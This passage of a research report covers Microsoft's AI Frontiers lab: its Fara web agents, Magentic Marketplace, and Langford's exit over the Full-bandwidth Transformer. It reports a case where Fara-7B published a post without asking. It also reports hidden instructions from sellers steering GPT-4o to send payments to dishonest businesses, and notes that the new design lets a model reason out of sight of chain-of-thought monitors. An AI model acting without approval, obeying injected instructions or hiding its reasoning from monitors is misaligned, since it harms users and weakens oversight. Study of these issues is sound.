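Each attempt then goes through three automatic checks. The first compares the actions and final answer with the request. The second scores the attempt against a checklist written for that task, with a pass mark of 80%. The third inspects the screenshots, so it can catch an agent that reports a price that never appeared on screen. The checks' results matched human judgments 83% of the time and had a false-positive rate of about 17%, so some failed attempts must have entered the training data.

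At first, only 9% of single-item shopping tasks and 3% of flight bookings succeeded, but using a commercial browser-hosting service more than tripled both rates. Awadallah and colleagues eventually collected 145,603 successful attempts, costing about $1 each, across some 70,000 websites.

They used these to train one model to do the work of the whole team of agents. Fara-7B takes the three latest screenshots and a record of its earlier steps as input, then outputs brief reasoning and one action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The lab built it on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that can read images, rather than on Phi. By this time the lab stood out more for its training data than for its base models.

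On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, Fara-7B succeeded 73.5% of the time at an average cost of 2.5 cents per task, while OpenAI's computer-use model succeeded 70.9% of the time at 91 cents. OpenAI's model did better on Online-Mind2Web, a harder set, scoring 42.9% to Fara-7B's 34.1%, and both were far behind an agent running on GPT-5. The WebVoyager score came from an AI judge, but when the browser-hosting company Browserbase had people check Fara-7B's work, they put its accuracy at 62%.

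The safety tests were small. Fara-7B stopped before the critical point in 19 of 23 tasks on copies of popular websites. Three of the four lapses were minor, such as marking an email as read, but in the fourth it published a post without asking. It refused 82% of 111 harmful requests. The team advised users to run the model in an isolated environment, watch it while it worked and never give it a password.

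### Fara-1.5

An agent training on live websites should not send real emails or buy real flights, so Fara-7B's training data had no examples of what happens after a critical point. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) solved this with six working imitations of online services, including email, a calendar and a marketplace. A coding agent built each imitation from recordings of people using the real service, and staff typically sent it back for corrections three to five times.

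The imitation sites also made checking more reliable. If the task is to move a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, the researchers can compare the calendar's database before and after, and a language model checks that the meeting moved and nothing else changed. On a live site, the checker can use only screenshots.

To test whether skills learned on imitation websites carry over to real ones, the team built replicas of four sites, including GitHub and Apple's. Training on the replicas raised a model's success rate on the live sites from 73.4% to 83.4%. The control model had trained on a small amount of unrelated data, so part of the gain could come from additional training of any kind, but the result is good evidence that the replicas were realistic enough to be useful.

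The team also replaced the Orchestrator and WebSurfer with a single agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to produce the examples. Success on Online-Mind2Web rose from 67% to 83%. Because the underlying model changed at the same time, the comparison doesn't show that one agent is inherently better than two, but it fits the suspicion that AutoGen-style multi-agent systems had partly made up for weaker models.

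Rajeswaran led the training of Fara-1.5, which came in three sizes, and Awadallah led the project. The table shows the success rates that Awadallah and colleagues reported.

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 34.1% |
| Fara-1.5, 4 billion parameters | 80.8% | 57.3% |
| Fara-1.5, 9 billion parameters | 86.6% | 63.4% |
| Fara-1.5, 27 billion parameters | 89.3% | 72.3% |
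| OpenAI Operator | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 agent that produced the training examples | 93.4% | 83.4% |

The smallest new model easily beat Fara-7B, so the improvement did not come from size, although the newer version of Qwen it was built on must have helped. Operator dates from January 2025 and was old by June 2026. The GPT-5.4 agent better represents the state of the art, and it still scored 11 points higher than the largest Fara model on the harder test. On a revised version of the lab's own benchmark of neglected tasks, such as job applications and house-hunting, the nine-billion-parameter model reached the correct final result only 32% of the time.

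Fara-7B stopped at critical points, but Fara-1.5 asks for approval and then finishes the job. To teach the model this, the team sorted tasks by whether the user had given permission, specified the task fully and supplied the necessary personal details. They discarded any example in which the agent crossed a critical point without approval.

All three sizes refused each of the 111 harmful requests that Fara-7B had sometimes accepted. But the team had trained them on reworded variants of those requests, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how they would respond to new kinds of harmful requests. Awadallah and colleagues still called the model a research preview.

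### Supervising agents, and letting them trade

Amershi, Fourney and Bansal concentrated on the people who use agents. In May 2025, with Mozannar and others, they released Magentic-UI, an interface for working alongside agents developed from Magentic-One. The user can edit the agents' plan before they begin and take over the browser at any point. Some actions always require the user's approval, and borderline ones require it if a language model classifies them as hard to undo.

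Constant requests for approval would defeat the purpose of an agent, so the team measured how much occasional help improved accuracy. They had a language model stand in for the user and gave it extra information about how to solve each task. With its help, Magentic-UI's accuracy on GAIA questions rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, and the agent asked for help on only 10% of the tasks. Real users often have less information than this stand-in had, so 51.9% is probably close to the best case.

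For Magentic Marketplace, published in November 2025, Bansal, Amershi and colleagues built a simulated market in which agents acting for 100 customers dealt with agents acting for 300 businesses. A customer's agent might search for restaurants serving certain dishes, message several, compare their offers and pay one. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

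The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate the customer's agent with invented credentials, fake popularity or hidden instructions. These attempts did not work on Claude Sonnet 4, but the hidden instructions led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest businesses. Newer models may do better, but a shopper would have no obvious way of knowing that the agent had taken the first offer or been manipulated.

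SentinelBench tests how well agents handle tasks that require waiting, such as "tell me when this flight gets cheaper." Agents tend either to check constantly, which is expensive, or to give up. Microsoft described an early version in October 2025, with 28 scenarios on simulated websites, alongside a method that lets an agent choose how often to check. On two-hour tasks, the method raised the success rate from 5.6% to 38.9%. Microsoft Research dates the full paper to June 2026 and lists Fourney, Bansal, Mozannar and Amershi among its authors. Awadallah's group cited it that month when naming monitoring as a possible next skill for Fara.

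### The 2026 mission

By July 2026 the lab had rewritten its mission around agents. Its original mission was to improve the trade-offs between capability, efficiency and safety. On its Microsoft Research page, the lab now says that generative AI will fulfil its promise only when people see the world through an "agent-native lens", with agents and humans working together in private life and business.

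The page lists three themes. "Adaptive agents" run for long periods and learn as they go, "agentic robustness" means performing reliably in real conditions, and "agentic ecosystems" covers redesigning work for a world with many agents. Magentic Marketplace and the studies of where agents fail fit the last two themes well. Adaptive agents were still mostly an ambition. Fara-1.5 can note a fact for later in the same task, but it learns new skills only when researchers retrain it, a limitation Kamar had also seen in the models of early 2024.

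## Autumn 2026: the lab moves into Microsoft AI and John Langford leaves

In early September 2026 Microsoft moved AI Frontiers from Microsoft Research into Microsoft AI. Microsoft Research announced the move on the lab's page on 14 September and listed the lab's releases as the Phi and Fara models, AutoGen, AgentInstruct and the three Magentic projects. The lab also claimed to have done pioneering work in benchmarking, safety research and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). It said that its goal, advanced research on agents and models, would stay the same after the move.

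The page still included the mission and the three research themes. The notice contained no names, but the page listed Ece Kamar as corporate vice president and lab director, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026).

The list of achievements did not include the recent work of several researchers in New York, who were looking for better ways to design and train language models. John Langford was one of them. On 6 November he announced in a blog post that he had left and that AI Frontiers was over.

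### Microsoft AI's leaders and plans

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, and Karén Simonyan, its chief scientist, came to Microsoft in 2024 from Inflection, an AI start-up Suleyman had co-founded. In November 2025 Suleyman set up a Superintelligence Team to pursue what he calls humanist superintelligence. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes this as very capable AI that serves people, tends to specialise in particular problems and is not highly autonomous.

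Microsoft had long depended on OpenAI for its most capable models. Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that his division had spent about a year on a "self-sufficiency effort", while also seeking early access to OpenAI's best models through 2030. In an interview at Microsoft's 2026 Build conference, he discussed seven new in-house models for tasks including reasoning, coding, voice and images (eWeek, *Microsoft AI CEO*).

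The division also hired well-known academics. In spring 2026 GeekWire reported that Ali Farhadi, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna were joining while keeping their posts at the University of Washington. Farhadi had until recently headed the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. By August he was running the Superintelligence Team.

MSR also got a new head in March 2026, when Igor Tsyganskiy took over from Peter Lee. Lee had led MSR since September 2022, including when AI Frontiers opened, and became president of Microsoft Science. GeekWire reported that Lee said on LinkedIn he wanted fewer management duties and more time for technical work.

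About three weeks after the lab moved, Lee announced that he was leaving Microsoft. Stiffler (2026) reported the news on 1 October in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*. Lee then told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, that he would advise the Mercedes team on AI, initially for one year. Herrera describes Lee's exit after 16 years as part of a wave of senior departures from Microsoft but does not connect it with AI Frontiers. Lee was no longer in charge of MSR when the lab moved.

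### Langford's argument

Langford was a founding member of MSR's New York group and the main developer of Vowpal Wabbit, a free machine-learning program that first appeared in 2007. It learns from one example at a time, so it can handle datasets too large for a computer's memory. In 2021 he was president of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences.

At AI Frontiers, Langford and several New York colleagues were trying to develop "new fundamental capabilities". He names three projects. Next Latent trains a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next word. Dion3 improves on Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The Full-bandwidth Transformer changes how a model carries internal information from one word to the next.

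Langford accepts that the merger could have made sense. Joining two AI organisations can concentrate effort, and each was ahead of the other in some areas, although Microsoft AI was much larger. He objected to the philosophy of the leaders who had come from Inflection, which he describes as "scaling, and aggressively not research". Scaling means improving models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more data.

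He concedes that bigger models make better predictions and that, for a business, the returns to scale are far more predictable than the returns to research. But he thinks it shortsighted to give up innovation entirely because scaling is safer. In a company that only scales, most of the work is collecting, generating and refining data, which was very different from what his group did. He adds that there was "plenty of evidence" that Microsoft AI did not really want the lab, but he does not describe any of it.

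Langford also talked to people at MSR about returning. He decided against it partly because he wanted his research to be used in practice. Inside Microsoft AI he had been unable to get his group's innovations adopted "or even seriously considered", and he expected even less success from MSR. He also believed that MSR no longer kept its basic bargain with researchers, that good work leads to good things. In his view, the lab had done good work and Microsoft had reorganised it without its consent. He would not be surprised if the same thing happened to others.

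### The Full-bandwidth Transformer

Langford's main example of what research can save is the design that Wang, Cai and colleagues published in August 2026 in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. Xi Wang (not AutoGen's Chi Wang) and Ziyang Cai did the work as interns at AI Frontiers, and Langford was the last author.

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, it passes a long list of numbers, its internal state, up through a stack of layers that refine it. The models in this study had 24 layers and a state of 1,536 numbers. In a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, only the chosen token returns from the top of the stack to the bottom. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, that token carries at most 17 bits. Each layer can also use earlier tokens, but only what the layers below it computed for them. The model therefore has to write the results of its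 higher layers out in words or compute them again.

The new design sends the whole top state back to the bottom along with the token. The token's own numbers control how much of each part of the old state gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation needed to generate each token.

Feedback makes training harder. A standard transformer can learn from every position in a text at once because the text is already there. With feedback, each position depends on the finished state of the one before it, so the model would have to process the text token by token. The researchers instead ran the model over the whole text more than once. On each new pass, they took the top states from the previous pass, moved them one position along and fed them in at the bottom.

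Extra passes take more computing time, so the team used them only late in training. In the main schedule, the model made one pass over 75% of the data, two passes over 22% and three over 3%. The three-pass share kept the model's performance steady through 30 rounds of feedback; without it, the model became unstable when the feedback continued for longer than it had in training.

The table shows how models with one billion parameters performed after further training to follow instructions. For the programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, a problem counts as solved if any of three attempts works.

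| Test | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, prompt read twice | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 68.4% | 71.0% | 71.8% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 46.4% | 45.4% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval | 44.9% | 47.2% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| MBPP | 40.3% | 40.6% | 41.7% | 41.9% |

The gains over a standard model trained on the same data are modest, and the design did slightly worse on MATH-500 unless it read the prompt twice. But in arithmetic it beat a model trained on two and a half times as much data. Wang and colleagues estimate that, overall, their models match or approach standard ones trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens.

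### How much money could it save?

Langford suggests that a variant of the design might be comparable to a model twice its size, which would halve the cost of training and running models. He asks readers to work out what that would be worth to an industry whose investments approach a trillion dollars.

The Full-bandwidth Transformer paper does not support a saving that large. Its 1.5 figure refers to data, and the extra passes use up much of the benefit. The main schedule averages 1.28 passes, so training on 400 billion tokens takes about as much computing as training normally on 512 billion. If the result equals a standard model trained on 600 billion, it saves about 15% of the computing. The paper also compares models of the same size, which cost about the same to run.

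Langford bases the claim about size on work by the Chinese company ByteDance. ByteDance Seed's *Recycler*, released in late October 2026, uses a similar kind of feedback. The team reports that its models outperform others with two to three times as many parameters, at almost no extra cost per token. If that held generally, a company could use a model half the size and spend roughly half as much on running it. But the team found the benefit particularly strong in reasoning and mathematics, so a model that must also recall many facts might gain less.

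Outside researchers reported more cautious results. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the Full-bandwidth Transformer with their own design, in which every layer can draw on several deeper layers from the previous token. Their design performed better at all three model sizes they tested, up to four billion parameters. At the smallest size, 1.6 billion parameters, it was worth 1.38 times as much training data, so the Full-bandwidth Transformer was worth less than that in their set-up. They had an interest in showing that their own design was better, but they also confirmed that feedback helps in models larger than those Langford's group had tested.

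Langford has good reason to say that this line of research is worthwhile, since three separate teams have found gains. Halving costs is a hopeful extrapolation, but his argument holds without it, because cutting even 15% from the computing bill for training would be worth a great deal to a company that builds large models.

Microsoft AI also had practical reasons to hesitate. Wang and colleagues had not tested the design above one billion parameters. In its current form it does not work with multi-token prediction, which speeds models up by having them write several tokens at once, and it complicates some kinds of reinforcement learning. It also has a safety drawback, which they acknowledge. Developers look for bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes down, and this design lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it. Wang and colleagues suggest building monitors that read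 the internal state directly.

### Does Microsoft AI reject research?

Microsoft AI's leaders describe their division differently. Suleyman has written that he wants the Superintelligence Team to be the best place in the world "to research and build AI". When he launched it, he told Axios (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025) that he was looking for people with "more fundamental research capabilities". The academics he hired the following spring fit that description.

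Farhadi's account bears more directly on the dispute. In late August 2026, days before the merger, he told GeekWire that companies would now compete on cost, reliability, specialisation and deployment at scale, rather than simply on building larger models. He called matching a model's quality at a fraction of the cost "a no-brainer". A team with that aim should, in principle, have been interested in the Full-bandwidth Transformer.

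But Farhadi also said that his team puts off much of the long list of things it believes it should do, to keep a "laser focus" on its main mission of building high-quality general and specialised models. A team like that could easily pass over a newcomer's unproven design, even if its leaders valued research. That would explain Langford's experience without the hostility to research that he blamed for it. He also spent at most two months at Microsoft AI, which is very little time to get a new design into a large company's models.

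His complaint that scaling reduces the job to data work also applies to only part of the lab. Awadallah's group had built its reputation on generating and filtering training data, from Orca to Fara, and Microsoft AI seems to need those skills for the specialised models it plans. The merger may well have been a bad fit for the New York researchers but a reasonable one for the people who built agents.

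Langford's post is the only detailed public account from inside the lab. EconoTimes covered it on 15 November and compared it with the September notice, but included no reply from Microsoft or comment from former colleagues.

### The other leaders and the lab's work since September

Langford writes that every other founding member of the leadership team "seems to have come to a similar conclusion". He does not name them or make clear whether they had left Microsoft, planned to leave or merely agreed with him about Microsoft AI.

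The director's entry that EconoTimes cited is the best public indication of Kamar's position, but the page is dated September and may not reflect later changes. Awadallah, Amershi, Fourney and Bansal were on the July roster, two months before the move. Neither the September notice nor Langford's post gives a current position for any of them, or for Rafah Hosn, the lab's product manager. Langford says only that he "situated my folks" as best he could before leaving.

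He does confirm that there will be no internships with the AI Frontiers researchers in the coming year. This loss matters more than it might at another lab because interns led the work on the Full-bandwidth Transformer.

The future of the lab's open releases is less clear. Microsoft let anyone download the Phi and Fara models, and the lab's page still includes a commitment to publish research and contribute to open source. Farhadi told GeekWire that he remained "a big advocate of open source" and did not rule out open models from Microsoft, but GeekWire saw no sign that any were coming soon. He spoke before the lab joined Microsoft AI, so his remarks do not settle what will happen to Fara.

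On safety, the lab kept "agentic robustness" as one of its three themes, but the September notice lists safety research and red teaming only among past achievements and describes no specific safety project at Microsoft AI.
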